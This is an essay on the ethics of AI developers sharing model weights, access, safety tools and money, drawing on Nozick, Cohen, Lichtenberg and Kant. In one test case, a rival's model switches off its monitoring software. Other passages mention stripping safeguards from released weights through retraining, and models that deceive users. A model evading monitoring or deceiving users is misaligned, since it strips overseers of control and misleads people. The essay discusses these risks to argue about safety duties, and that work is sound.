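# Do AI developers have a duty to share capabilities and safety tools?

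## What developers could share, and the kinds of duty in question

AI developers are companies that build large AI models, the systems behind chatbots, coding agents and a growing number of scientific tools. Some have models that nobody outside the company can match, and some have tests and software that make such models safer. Nearly everyone accepts that developers have negative duties, which are duties not to do things such as harm, coerce or deceive others. Moral and political philosophers disagree about whether developers also have a positive duty to share what they have, a positive duty being one to do or provide something for others. Some try to derive this duty from the developer's own autonomy. Others think that a further premise about community is needed, and others base the duty on the need of the people who would benefit.

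### The forceps and the seat belt

In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) approach the question through two older inventions. The Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed the obstetric forceps in the early 1600s. Until then, a doctor facing an obstructed birth could try a caesarean section, which often killed the mother, or break her pubic bone, or attempt a dangerous late termination. The family kept the instrument secret for more than three generations, carrying it in closed bags and using it under surgical drapes. In 1723 the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn publicly demonstrated a similar device of his own, and forceps entered standard practice within a decade.

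The Chamberlens did try to sell their secret. According to Phillips, in *Men-Midwives of the past*, Hugh Chamberlen went to Paris in 1670 hoping to find a buyer. He tried to deliver a patient of the obstetrician François Mauriceau, but failed and fatally ruptured her uterus. In the 1680s the family sought a patent and offered the secret to other English practitioners. Those attempts also failed, though a historical sketch from the University of Houston adds that Hugh apparently sold it later to doctors in the Netherlands. Gooch, in *A Practical Compendium of Midwifery*, describes a petition to the House of Commons, found in the Essex house, in which a Chamberlen lamented the deaths that ignorant midwives caused and hinted that he would disclose his method for a sum of money. The family refused to share the secret without payment, so its position was closer to that of a company selling a product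 than to plain hoarding.

The seat belt's history was different. In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, designed the modern three-point belt, with one strap across the chest and one across the hips. Volvo opened the patent, so other car makers could use the design without paying royalties. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite estimates that the belt has saved 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone. Volvo says it opened the patent "immediately", but Lemelson-MIT's short biography, *Nils Bohlin*, seems to place the decision nearer 1963, by which time every Volvo had the belts in the front seats. If the later date is right, Volvo had a head start of about four years. Volvo also gave away only the design, so other manufacturers still had to pay for their own steel and webbing.

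The two histories show that a decision to share can matter a great deal, but not that Volvo owed anyone the patent. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh need an argument that sharing is obligatory as well as admirable. Their Central Claim about advanced technologies is that "everyone has a claim to benefit materially from their invention and use", and they think such technologies belong to the world only in this sense. "Everyone" includes people who contributed nothing directly. "Materially" means that an opportunity to benefit, or the absence of obstacles, is not enough. An "advanced" technology is one that profoundly affects many aspects of life and can be expected to do enormous good, depending on how people distribute and use it. They defend the claim with five arguments, based on human rights, beneficence (promoting the good of others), the luck of birth, shared knowledge and the world economy.

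This is the strongest current statement of a positive duty in this area because it covers every person alive and does not lapse once basic needs are met. Gabriel works at Google DeepMind, one of the companies the duty would bind. But the duty gives people a claim to benefit from a technology, not to have the technology itself. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh leave the mechanism open, and free access, affordable sale or a share of the profits could each satisfy the claim, depending on the case. They also allow inventors a larger return than other people, and reject only a moral claim to exclusive benefit. A developer could in principle accept this, pay generously into a global fund, and keep every model and safety tool to itself. Whether that would be good enough depends partly on what the developer has.

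### What there is to share

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Clare, Manning and Dennis) sorts what could be shared into development resources (computing power, data, training know-how), access to finished systems, and financial proceeds. It has no separate category for safety tools. A more useful division for a single company is model weights, supervised access, safety tools, research findings and money, because these differ a good deal in how much they cost to copy and in what can go wrong when they are shared.

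A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model. Copying the file costs next to nothing, but Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that released weights are of little use without computing infrastructure and technical skill. The main danger is that release is irreversible. A developer that hosts a model on its own machines can watch for abuse, cut off a user, improve the safeguards or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how the developer loses each of these powers over any copy that someone downloads. Other people can then remove the safeguards with further training. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, acknowledge these problems but also list substantial benefits, among them independent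 scrutiny, private and offline use, and adaptation to languages that commercial developers neglect. They add that the computing needs of the largest models limit the risk of misuse mostly to well-resourced actors. Those needs also exclude people who could benefit from the models but can't afford to run them.

With supervised access, the developer keeps the weights and lets others send requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three levels of such access (use through an app, use through code, and customisation on the developer's own service) before downloadable weights and full release with data and training code. Anthropic currently offers one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards around cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in those fields apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2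 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the price as $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent by the user and $40 per million returned by the model. These prices don't show what the service costs Anthropic, but every answer uses chips that could have served someone else, so giving supervised access away costs more with each person who takes it up.

Safety tools include any software, test, method or finding that makes AI systems, or things exposed to them, safer. Most are as easy to copy as a document, but some are more dangerous to publish than others. A method for catching a model that deceives its users probably helps honest developers far more than anyone else, whereas a list of unrepaired software flaws is as useful to an attacker as to a defender.

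Research findings are what economists call non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh nonetheless accept limits on sharing knowledge that can be used for harm as well as benefit, and suggest that developers can provide the benefit through tools or services instead. Money, by contrast, is no longer available to the developer once given away. It carries little direct danger, and Clare and colleagues think it gives recipients the most flexibility, but it may leave them with no part in developing the technology.

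How much companies can withhold depends on their lead. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the top two models on the research group Epoch AI's capability index in November 2026 came from Anthropic and OpenAI. In the September ranking reproduced in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the top four models were closed and the next four were open. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the best open-weight model about three months behind on December 3, not counting any stronger models that companies keep private. Computing power is harder to catch up on. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that each of five developers was using the equivalent of roughly 600,000 to 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025.

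Three months is far shorter than the Chamberlens' century of secrecy, so a duty to share weights might often be about when to release them. This reasoning doesn't extend to expensive services or to unpublished safety tools, and none of these rankings measures how widely such tools spread.

### Kinds of duty

A company can keep a negative duty towards everyone at once by holding back, but positive duties compete with one another, because money and hours spent on one person are not available for the next. That is one reason why philosophers commonly treat duties to help as imperfect, meaning that they are binding but leave the holder some choice about when, how and whom to help. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe the duties arising from positive human rights in this way. A company that never helped anyone would still breach an imperfect duty. Much of the case for allowing this choice rests on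 scarcity, but a firm that gives a file to one laboratory still has it to give to the next.

Duties also differ in where they come from. A person owes a general duty to anyone, regardless of past dealings, while a special duty arises from a promise, a relationship, a benefit received or a harm done. This distinction is independent of the others. For example, a developer that has promised a hospital a year's access has a duty that is both positive and special, and has hardly any choice about how to fulfil it. Special duties are much less controversial than general ones, since even people who deny any general duty to help strangers mostly agree that people should keep their promises and repair the damage they do. Much of the argument about sharing AI is therefore an attempt to show that a duty to strangers is really a special duty, perhaps because the strangers contributed something that the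 developer has used.

Moral judgments about sharing also differ in strength. Someone who says that Volvo did right to open its patent may mean only that Volvo deserves praise for it and would have deserved no blame for collecting royalties. A stronger view is that collecting them would have been wrong. A still stronger view is that others would have been justified in forcing Volvo to share, for instance through a law that made it license the design.

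People often confuse the claims that sharing is good, that morality requires it, and that others may enforce it, but an objection to one may not refute the others. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge critics who grant that sharing is good but doubt that morality requires it. They also discuss the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that people who passively benefit from a public good do not thereby owe a contribution towards it. They read him as arguing against an obligation that others may enforce by coercion, so fairness may still call for a contribution. If so, a sound libertarian case against compulsory sharing would not show that a company does nothing wrong when it refuses. Likewise, proving that refusal is wrong would not entitle a government to seize a model.

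### Autonomy and community

The word "autonomy" needs similar care. Darwall (2006), in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, traces it to politics, where it meant a state's right to run its own affairs. He finds that English writers began applying it to individuals only in the nineteenth century and soon meant different things by it.

Autonomy in its most familiar sense is free choice, the freedom to decide about one's own person, work and property. Darwall gives the example of a middle-aged woman whose parents press her to eat her broccoli. Even if they are right about her diet, their fault is more a lack of respect for her authority to decide for herself than a lack of care. A developer that answers a request for its model with "we built it, and we choose who uses it" is appealing to free choice.

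Immanuel Kant, by contrast, understood autonomy as self-legislation, in which a rational will binds itself to principles that it could will for everyone. In this sense, a person can be fully autonomous while under a duty she would rather not have, because the principle comes from her own reason and not from someone else's command or her own desires.

Agency is the capacity to act voluntarily for one's own purposes. It is close to what Darwall calls "agential autonomy", where a person's behaviour is a genuine action that others can attribute to her. Agency is more basic than free choice, since a prisoner who has lost most of her free choice is still an agent.

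An argument about sharing can easily start with one of these ideas and finish with another. Free choice looks like a reason against any duty to share, whereas Kant's self-legislation is supposed to be a source of duties, and agency raises the question of what people need (food, health, some education) before they can act for purposes at all. Darwall thinks the first two are connected. He argues that people who claim a right to make their own choices address others as free and rational beings who can make claims in return, and that this already presupposes autonomy of the will. If he is right, a developer cannot invoke its freedom and also deny that others have any standing to make claims on it. That falls well short of a duty to share, since those claims might be only demands for non-interference.

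One way to close the gap is to add a community premise, a claim that some tie between people binds them to help one another. It comes in at least three forms:

- *Dependence.* Nobody learns to build AI models alone. The engineers had schools, courts and electricity, and on this view they owe something to the society that supplied them.
- *Joint undertaking.* The developer is taking part in a shared enterprise, such as science, whose participants owe each other a contribution.
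- *Membership.* Belonging to a community, whether a nation or humanity as a whole, carries duties in itself, whatever anyone has received or put in.

These grounds for a duty cover different people. A newborn has supplied the developer with nothing and takes part in no research, so dependence and joint undertaking give her at best an indirect claim. Membership in humanity includes her directly, but its defenders have to explain why eight billion people, most of whom will never meet, count as a community whose members have duties to each other. An argument from need doesn't require that explanation, because it holds that a sick person's condition gives anyone who can help a reason to do so, including a stranger.

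### Two test cases

A useful example is one in which promises and past harms cannot settle whether a developer has a duty to share. Suppose that a firm has written a test that reveals whether a model will switch off the software meant to monitor it. A rival that lacks the test is about to release a model without knowing that it has this fault. The firm has promised the rival nothing, did not cause the fault and has not lied about it. Copying the test would cost almost nothing, and publishing it would not help anyone do harm. But the firm could lose an advantage by sharing it, because customers who worry about safety will prefer the firm's products for as long as the rival's misbehave. If the firm keeps the test to itself, the people most likely to suffer are the rival's customers and bystanders, who may not know that the test exists.

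In the other case, a firm runs a model that reads medical scans better than most doctors in a poor country. Hospitals there want to use it but can't afford the price. The firm has never had dealings with the country. Patients are dying of conditions that the model would have caught, but each scan takes computing time that the firm could sell elsewhere, and serving every hospital would cost it a substantial amount every year. Giving the hospitals the model's weights would avoid that expense, but they have no machines that could run it, and with its safeguards removed the model could help somebody design a pathogen. The firm could also send money, which the health ministry might prefer to spend on nurses.

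## Negative duties: when refusing to share wrongs someone

A firm that keeps a model or a safety test to itself can say it has done nothing to anyone. Libertarians have developed this defence most fully, and Nozick's *Anarchy, State and Utopia* (1974) is still their central text. If the defence works, a developer could respect everyone's negative rights without sharing anything. But Nozick allowed exceptions, and a developer that has created a danger may have to give people something to avoid wronging them.

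### The libertarian case

Vallentyne (2011), in *Nozick’s Libertarian Theory of Justice*, sets out the principles behind Nozick's view. Applied to a developer, they run roughly as follows:

1. People own themselves. Nobody may use an engineer's body or labour without her consent.
2. People can also come to own other things, either by claiming what nobody owns (within a limit) or by getting them from an owner who agrees. A developer buys its chips and power and hires its staff.
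3. What people make from their own labour and property belongs to them, so the developer owns the model it has trained.
4. Other people may demand only that the developer not interfere with them, for instance by force, fraud or theft. They can demand more only if it has agreed to give more, or owes them compensation for a wrong.
5. Refusing to share the model does not interfere with anyone.

It follows that a developer that refuses violates nobody's rights, and that nobody may force it to share.

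Vallentyne reads Nozick as concerned only with duties that others may enforce, which make up a small part of morality, so this conclusion is narrower than it sounds. G. A. Cohen, a socialist philosopher and one of Nozick's leading critics, defends him on this point in *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality* (1986), noting that Nozick never discourages people from helping each other or denies that those who refuse may deserve blame.

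The idea that people own themselves is more attractive than it may first seem. Cohen asks his readers to imagine that eye transplants are easy, and that the state runs a lottery whose losers must each give an eye to a blind person. Even people on the left tend to hesitate at this, although nobody deserves to have been born with good eyes. But self-ownership without exceptions also has ugly consequences. In Vallentyne's example, a single hair from one person's head would yield an antidote that saves a thousand lives. If she fully owns herself, she may refuse to give up the hair, and nobody may take it. A libertarian can soften this by granting that she has a duty to give the hair, though not one that others may enforce. Vallentyne admits that the thousand would still die if she refused. He is nonetheless inclined to defend self-ownership, partly because a small sacrifice by one person would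 greatly benefit another in many situations, so an exception for the hair would apply to many other cases.

A safety test that is very easy to copy is like the hair in how little the owner gives up and how much others gain, but it is not part of anyone's body. Cohen thinks this difference matters because my arm being mine gives me at least a presumptive claim to control it, and he finds no comparable tie between a person and any piece of the outside world. *Nozick on Appropriation*, Cohen's earlier article, makes the related point that people never make things out of nothing, so everything somebody owns is made of something that once had no owner.

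Libertarians often object that forcing people to serve others is a kind of slavery. *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Initial Acquisition*, a reply to Cohen, argues that partial slavery is wrong even though it differs morally from full slavery. This objection is serious if a firm's engineers must run a free service for hospitals year after year, but much weaker if the firm must hand over a file that already exists.

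### The drug and the water hole

The limit on claiming unowned things comes from John Locke, who thought that anyone who takes something from nature must leave "enough and as good" for others. Under Nozick's version, known as the Lockean proviso, taking an unowned thing does not give a person a full and permanent right to it if this leaves others who can no longer use it worse off. As Cohen explains, the test compares how people fare now with how they would have fared if the thing had stayed open to everyone. An owner can also make up for a loss. In Cohen's example, someone fences off a public beach and charges a dollar a day, but improves it so much that every visitor would rather pay than have the old beach for free.

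Under Nozick's proviso, a person who loses only the chance to claim something for herself has no complaint, and neither does a shopkeeper who loses customers to a new competitor.

Nozick thinks a medical researcher who makes a drug from easily obtained chemicals violates nobody's rights by refusing to sell it except on his own terms, even if people need the drug to live. But he thinks a man may not claim the only water hole in a desert and charge whatever he likes for the water. The same applies if the man owned one of many water holes and the others dried up through no fault of his.

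Both men control something that other people will die without. But if the owner of the water hole had never come to the desert, others could still drink the water, whereas the drug would not exist without the researcher's work. Nozick confirms in a footnote that this is what matters. He writes that the case would be different if the last water hole had survived because its owner took special precautions.

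Nozick also holds that the water-hole owner's rights were limited from the start, because the proviso permanently applies to everything people acquire from nature. He therefore denies that the case is an emergency exception to those rights. He expects such cases to be extremely rare in a working market, since anyone who tries to buy up all of something drives up the price of what remains.

### Is a trained model more like the drug?

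On these principles, a trained model looks much like the drug. Hospitals that cannot afford a model for reading scans are no worse off than if nobody had trained it. But a developer's inputs may be scarce, unlike the researcher's chemicals, so the hospitals might have a better case if the firm had used up something others needed to build their own models. Nozick, however, gives scarcity less weight than one might expect.

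The five developers in Epoch AI's estimates each use computing power equivalent to at least several hundred thousand H100s, and the largest buyers could easily leave few chips for anyone else in some years. Even a firm that bought every chip on the market would not seem to breach Nozick's proviso, as long as others could still get the materials to make more. Nozick says the same of a person who bought the researcher's entire supply of the drug.

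Staff are an even clearer case. Vallentyne points out that Nozick's proviso limits only what people acquire from nature, not their rights over themselves or their transfer of those rights. A firm could therefore hire every expert in a field without breaching it. Training on a public web page leaves the page there for others to use. If a firm took data it had no right to, the data's owners can complain of theft, whatever the firm does with the model afterwards.

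Electricity comes closest to the water hole, because generating it and cooling the machines use land and water that nobody made. A data centre that ran a valley's only river dry would clearly breach the proviso. It would wrong the farmers downstream, but it could compensate them with money or piped water. The breach would not entitle the farmers to the model, or a hospital in another country to anything.

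Nozick's remarks on patents are less favorable to developers. An inventor who patents a device takes nothing from people who would never have had it, but the patent does deprive anyone who later invents the same device independently. Nozick concludes that independent inventors should be free to use and sell their inventions, though they may have to prove that they did not copy. Because people rarely try to reinvent what they already know about, a known invention makes independent discovery much less likely, so he suggests that patents should expire after roughly the time others would have needed to invent the device on their own. He reasons similarly about someone who finds a medicinal substance in a remote place and takes all of it. Nobody is worse off at first, but the longer he holds it, the more likely it becomes that somebody else would have found it, and his rights over it might shrink.

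By Nozick's standards, if the best open-weight models are only about three months behind the leaders, a right to stop others from building an equivalent model might have to lapse within months. A patent on a safety test also could not bind a rival that had written the same test independently. These limits restrict what a developer may stop others from doing, but they do not oblige it to give anything away. By the same standards, the Chamberlens would have wronged Palfijn if they had obtained a patent that prevented him from using his own forceps, but they did not wrong him by hiding theirs under a surgical drape.

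### Worse off than what?

Cohen's main objection is that Nozick makes only one comparison. In his example, two people, A and B, live off the same unowned land. With numbers in place of Cohen's letters, each gets 10 bushels of wheat a year. A then claims all the land and offers B 11 bushels a year to work on it under A's direction. B accepts because the alternative is to starve. The new arrangement is more productive, and A ends up with 16 bushels.

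A's claim satisfies the proviso, since B now has 11 bushels instead of 10. But B may be just as good an organiser as A. If B had claimed the land first, B would have 16 bushels and A would have 11. B may have held back only out of consideration for A. Cohen asks why B should have to accept a rule of "first come, first served". If B is the better organiser, both might have had more wheat with B in charge, yet the proviso still protects A's claim. It would do so even if B had designed the new system and A had contributed nothing except the claim to the land.

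Similarly, patients who can't use a model are no worse off than if nobody had claimed the resources that went into it. But they may be much worse off than if a public laboratory or a more generous company had claimed those resources first. Nozick gives no good reason for ignoring the second comparison.

This objection applies more strongly to a developer that uses scarce resources. In a footnote, Cohen grants that Nozick's researcher passes Locke's original test, which is much stricter than Nozick's own, because the chemicals are plentiful and others are left with as much as they had before. Cohen also describes an even stricter rule, under which people could keep something they had transformed only if nobody else had reason to want it, even in its new form. That would rule out keeping the drug, and presumably any useful model, but he does not argue for it. His complaint about "first come,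 first served" therefore has little force against a firm that wrote a safety test on ordinary computers, but it would have more against a firm that had contracted to buy most of a year's chip production.

Some libertarians reply by dropping the proviso. Vallentyne names Jan Narveson and Murray Rothbard, who think the first person to claim or work on a thing owns it. Vallentyne finds this implausible. Before anyone owns a path, everyone is free to walk on it, and it is hard to see why one person's claim should end that freedom when this leaves the others worse off.

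Nozick would reply that a system of private property makes people so much more productive that even those who own nothing gain. Something similar is probably true of AI, since people who own no part of a model can still benefit from using it. But Nozick is comparing private property only with having no organised system. Cohen objects that private property might do worse than some other organised system, such as one in which A and B had agreed to run the land together.

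Vallentyne describes a compromise that he and other "left-libertarians" favour in various forms. Owners keep the value they add to natural resources, but pay other people the competitive market value of the rights they have claimed over the raw resources. For an AI developer, this might mean a charge for the land, water and minerals used to build and run its data centres. The charge would probably be far less than the model is worth, and the developer could pay it in money instead of sharing technology.

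Cohen himself offers a better reply. He admits that if a system is compared with every reasonable alternative, someone will always have done better under one of them, so almost certainly no economic system could pass the test. He therefore suggests replacing Lockean tests with principles such as John Rawls's, which asks whether the worst-off group under a system is better off than the worst-off group would be under any other. That may well be a better way to judge an economy, but it doesn't address whether one firm has harmed anyone by refusing to share. Cohen has shown that Nozick's permission to exclude others rests on a weak premise, but not that refusing to share breaks a negative duty.

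### Can one firm bind everyone else?

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh raise another problem for exclusive ownership. Self-ownership mainly concerns oneself, but owning a thing places everyone else under a duty to leave it alone. They ask how one party's act, such as working on something, inventing it or fencing it in, could create a duty for people who never agreed to it. They add that the problem is greater if others have independent claims on the thing or helped to produce it.

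In *Imposing Duties and Original Appropriation*, van der Vossen traces this worry back at least to Samuel Pufendorf, a seventeenth-century jurist. If people are moral equals, none has the authority to make rules for the rest. Kant concluded that people can rightfully acquire property only within a political community whose laws represent everyone.

Van der Vossen replies for the Lockeans that people change each other's duties all the time without claiming any authority. If Andy stops shaving his head and his hair grows, Beth acquires a duty not to touch it. The rule that Beth may not touch Andy without permission already existed, and Andy has only changed the facts to which it applies. Van der Vossen thinks that acquiring property works the same way. Everyone already has a right to own whatever they properly acquire and a duty to respect what others properly acquire, and claiming a field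 only meets the condition for that right and duty to apply to it. *Does Initial Appropriation Create New Obligations?* argues against him that such claims do create new obligations.

Even if van der Vossen is right, his reply may make it harder for libertarians to deny that people have rights to be helped. He bases the right to own things on Joseph Raz's theory, in which a person has a right when one of her interests is enough to put others under a duty. People do have a strong interest in controlling the things they need for their projects. But a patient's interest in staying alive is surely at least as strong as a firm's interest in controlling a file, so anyone who defends property in this way needs a further reason to rule out rights to be helped. Van der Vossen does not offer one, and says that his argument does not depend on whether natural rights include positive ones.

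Even if the developer has no exclusive right to its model, it does not follow that anyone else has a right to receive it. To keep its weights secret, a firm only needs people not to break into its offices and computers, and even Kant thought a state could legitimately provide that kind of protection. The objection to exclusive rights matters more for patents and copyright, because these restrict people who have had no contact with the firm. If such rights had no moral basis, someone who found a leaked copy of a harmless model might do nothing wrong by using it, but the firm would still have no duty to send her one.

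### When avoiding harm means providing protection

The libertarian defence has so far held up fairly well for a firm that only refuses to share, but it is much weaker for a firm that has made other people less safe. Lichtenberg (2010), in *Negative Duties, Positive Duties, and the “New Harms”*, uses the example of a child drowning in a pond. Most people think a passer-by ought to wade in, and think so more strongly if the passer-by pushed the child in, even by accident. Lichtenberg concludes that someone who helped cause another person's suffering always has an extra reason to relieve it.

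Libertarians can accept that a duty not to harm people sometimes requires giving them something. In Vallentyne's account of Nozick, anyone who violates another person's rights owes compensation, and Nozick lets people acquire things in ways that would otherwise breach the proviso if they make up for the loss. The same reasoning applies before any harm has occurred. A firm with a duty not to endanger people must either refrain from the dangerous act or protect them well enough that the act no longer wrongs them. If the firm has already acted and can't take it back, as when thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights, protection is the only option left. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mention exposure to risk as a possible reason developers owe people payment, but they do not develop the idea.

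A full duty of this kind seems to require three conditions, the most important of which is causation. The firm's conduct must have made people less safe than they would otherwise have been. Lichtenberg quotes the traditional legal view that people are mainly responsible for harm that their own acts are enough to produce, without anyone else stepping in. Misuse of AI doesn't fit this view well, because a criminal usually has to act before the victim is harmed. But a locksmith who mailed a copy of the town's master key to every address would share the blame for the burglaries that followed.

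The danger must also be foreseeable, or the firm did nothing wrong by going ahead. A firm should not escape blame by declining to test its model, so a danger counts as foreseeable if reasonable testing would have revealed it. Even when nobody could have foreseen a danger, the firm that caused it may have more reason than others to help, like someone who accidentally knocks a child into a pond.

Lastly, the people at risk must not have consented. Nozick thinks rights protect people's choices, so someone who understands a risk and freely accepts it has waived her complaint. Some of a developer's customers may have accepted the risk in this way, but a hospital that has never used the model and becomes easier to attack because of it has not.

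None of this settles how much protection a firm owes. Lichtenberg suggests that a rule from American accident law, known as the Hand test, might be a useful model. A person is liable for failing to take a precaution only if its burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size:

*burden < probability × loss*

#### A firm whose model creates the danger

Suppose a developer releases a model that is very good at finding flaws in common software. The developer's own tests predicted this, and attackers soon use the model against hospitals that never agreed to the risk. All three conditions hold, so the developer owes these hospitals protection, perhaps by telling them which flaws the model can find in their systems, early enough to fix them. It should not charge for this help, since the hospitals need it only because of what the developer did.

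A firm owes this duty only to the people it has put at risk, and only for the danger it has added. Hospitals could not use it to demand free readings of medical scans. They also could not demand access to the model if a software patch would protect them just as well.

#### A firm that merely holds the remedy

The firm with a test for models that switch off their monitoring software did not cause the fault in its rival's model, so the duty of a risk-creator does not apply to it. Nozick would class it with the medical researcher. The same is true of the firm whose model reads scans, because it did not make anyone ill.

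Small changes to the story can give the firm a negative duty again. The firm would wrong its rival if it lied about having the test, or if the fault came from a training method that it had published knowing the danger. It might also do wrong if it announced that it would soon publish a test, let other firms abandon their own work on one, and then kept it. Without some such fact, the firm has harmed nobody. Lichtenberg's argument does not settle how strong the firm's reason to share is. A person who pushed the child into the pond has two reasons to rescue her, but the reason every passer-by has may already be very strong.

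#### Many firms that each add a little

Lichtenberg is mainly interested in what she calls the "New Harms", which very many people contribute to but no single person causes. Climate change is her chief example. Driving a car is harmless in itself, and one driver who gives it up makes hardly any difference. In other cases, such as buying goods made by exploited workers, she thinks the act is wrong whatever anyone else does.

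AI misuse could easily resemble climate change in this respect. Suppose twenty firms release similar models, and each release raises a hospital's yearly risk of a $10 million attack by a tenth of a percentage point. A protective system would cost $50,000 a year. Each firm adds an expected loss of only $10,000 a year, so if the Hand test applies to each firm separately, none has to pay for the system. Together, however, they add an expected loss of $200,000 a year, four times the cost of preventing it.

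Each firm could also say that attackers would use another model if it withdrew its own. Lichtenberg answers this kind of excuse by citing the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that people should ask whether their act belongs to a set of acts that together harm others. She proposes that each contributor should do its fair share, which here might be $2,500 a year towards the system. She does not settle whether firms that pay must do more when others refuse, but she thinks the answer should be the same for duties to avoid harm as for duties to help.

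This undermines one of the main attractions of negative duties. People have often regarded them as strict because they seem easy to fulfil. Most of us can go through life without killing or robbing anyone. Lichtenberg's examples suggest that avoiding harm can take as much money and attention as helping does. She also notes that, for complex events over long periods, nobody can say how people would have fared otherwise, which makes it hard to say who has harmed them. If a developer promises only to do no harm, the promise may be expensive to keep, and it may be unclear what it requires.

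### Regulation built on negative rights

Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, nevertheless think negative rights are the best starting point for international rules on AI. They propose that all AI systems should respect a core list of rights, such as the rights to life, to property and not to suffer torture. These constraints would normally take priority over a system's goals. A court or similar body would have the final say on what counts as a violation, and developers would train advanced systems to predict its judgments and reject plans it would forbid.

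Their main reason is that countries dispute positive rights, especially economic and social ones, more than negative rights. Even authoritarian governments do not want dangerous machines attacking people in their streets. Bajgar and Horenovsky also regard the state as the natural provider of things like health care and pensions, and see no reason why every AI system should have to supply them. They do not deny that AI could help fulfil positive rights, but would encourage this by other means.

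This is a sensible way to choose rules that many governments might sign. It does not show that developers have only negative duties, and Bajgar and Horenovsky say they make no moral argument for human rights in particular. The agreement may also weaken once negative duties become demanding, as Lichtenberg expects. More importantly for sharing, the proposal covers what developers' systems must not do, but not who should provide the tools for building systems that comply. A small company might want to comply but lack a test that a larger one has. The larger company could satisfy every rule on the list while keeping the test to itself and watching its rival release a faulty model.

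## Kant's argument from a rational will to a duty to help

In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant imagines a man who is doing well and sees other people struggling with hardships he could easily relieve. The man takes nothing from them and doesn't even envy them, but he decides not to help. He respects everyone's negative rights, so Nozick would say that nobody may force him to do more. Kant thinks the man is still failing in a duty, which comes from his own rational will.

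### A world in which nobody helps

Kant tests what he calls maxims, the personal policies on which people act. A policy is acceptable only if the person who holds it could also will that everyone follow it, as if by a law of nature. Applied to this man, the test runs as follows:

1. His maxim is never to help anyone in distress, though he will not harm people or take what is theirs.
2. He imagines a world in which everybody lives by this maxim, as reliably as stones fall.
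3. He asks whether such a world is possible. Kant thinks it is. People might even get along better there than they do now, when many of them talk about sympathy and then cheat each other.
4. He asks whether he could will that world to exist. Kant thinks he couldn't, because he might one day need other people's help, and his own law would have removed any hope of it.
5. He must therefore give up the maxim.

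A lying promise fails earlier, at step 3. If everyone who needed money made promises they meant to break, nobody would believe such promises, and lying would no longer get anyone the money. Kant associates failure at step 3 with strict duties, and failure at step 4 with wider duties that leave people more choice.

The argument rules out only a policy of never helping. A developer that keeps all its models secret but gives generously to hospitals does not have that policy, so step 5 gives it no obvious reason to release anything.

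Even so, this test rarely produces a positive duty. In a note to his translation of Kant, Allen Wood points out that it normally only rules out particular policies. When Kant later listed people's ethical duties in *The Metaphysics of Morals*, he based fifteen of them on the idea that humanity is an end in itself, and only the duty to help on anything like universal law. Wood's explanation for this exception is that all rational beings pursue their own happiness, and so want other people's help with it. Morality can then require them to want that help on terms that apply to everyone, so if I want others to care about my happiness, I must care about theirs.

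### Prudence and true needs

Step 4 can be read as advice to help others now so that they will help you later, as a kind of insurance. According to *Herman and Mutual Aid (I)* (2012), a blog post on the work of the American philosopher Barbara Herman, this reading goes back to Arthur Schopenhauer, and Henry Sidgwick repeated a version of it. If this reading is right, the duty depends on how likely you are to need help, and a rich, healthy person might reasonably risk not helping others. Kant himself remarks, in a footnote on the Golden Rule, that many people would gladly go without help if this excused them from giving any.

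But prudence would be a poor reason for the man in the example to help anyone, because his refusal does not bring about a world in which nobody helps. Other people will go on calling ambulances for him. Kant objects that the man makes an exception of himself. People who break a duty, he says, still want it to remain the general rule, with an exemption for themselves.

This complaint fails against someone who sincerely does not want other people's help. Herman argues in "Mutual Aid and Respect for Persons" (1984) that no human being can rationally take that position. Anyone who wills an end must also will the means to it, and the only means people have are their own abilities, things, and the services of others. Nobody can be sure that abilities and things will always be enough.

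Herman imagines a "negative Stoic" who tries to escape the argument by giving up every end that would require help. The Stoic might be able to give up a career or a hobby, but nobody can rationally give up what she needs in order to act for purposes at all. Herman calls these "true needs", and they resemble the conditions of agency from which the philosopher Alan Gewirth derived rights. The Stoic's plan may also defeat itself, since she might need help to resist the temptation to want more.

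The blog calls this answer to the Stoic inconclusive and questions whether Herman's argument avoids relying on prudence. That doubt seems too strong. A prudent person asks how likely she is to need help and how much she would mind going without it, and Herman's argument depends on neither. A better objection is that people risk their lives for trivial reasons, such as driving to a restaurant, so they might also accept a small risk of dying without help. Herman could answer that the driver still wants an ambulance to come if she crashes. This is true of most drivers, but it doesn't fully answer one who would give up the ambulance in return for never having to help anyone else.

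### A developer that expects never to need help

Suppose a developer owns power stations and chip factories, AI systems do most of its work, and its directors are confident that they will never need charity. Under Herman's argument, this confidence does not exempt them from the duty to help, because the argument depends on what they could need, not on what they expect to need. If the duty were a kind of insurance, they could reasonably decline it.

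The directors might reply that they can always pay for help. A world in which nobody helps for free could still have doctors and fire brigades for hire, and rich people could will that world at little risk to themselves. But some emergencies leave no chance to hire anyone. Stohr (2011), in *Kantian Beneficence and the Problem of Obligatory Aid*, describes an elderly man unconscious at the wheel of a car that has run off a secluded road. Even a billionaire in his position would depend on whoever happened to drive past.

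This answer works because the directors are human. The company itself may not have true needs. Its owners can rationally decide to close it, so its survival is not an end that anyone must will. The universal-law argument therefore applies more securely to the people who decide what a company shares than to the company.

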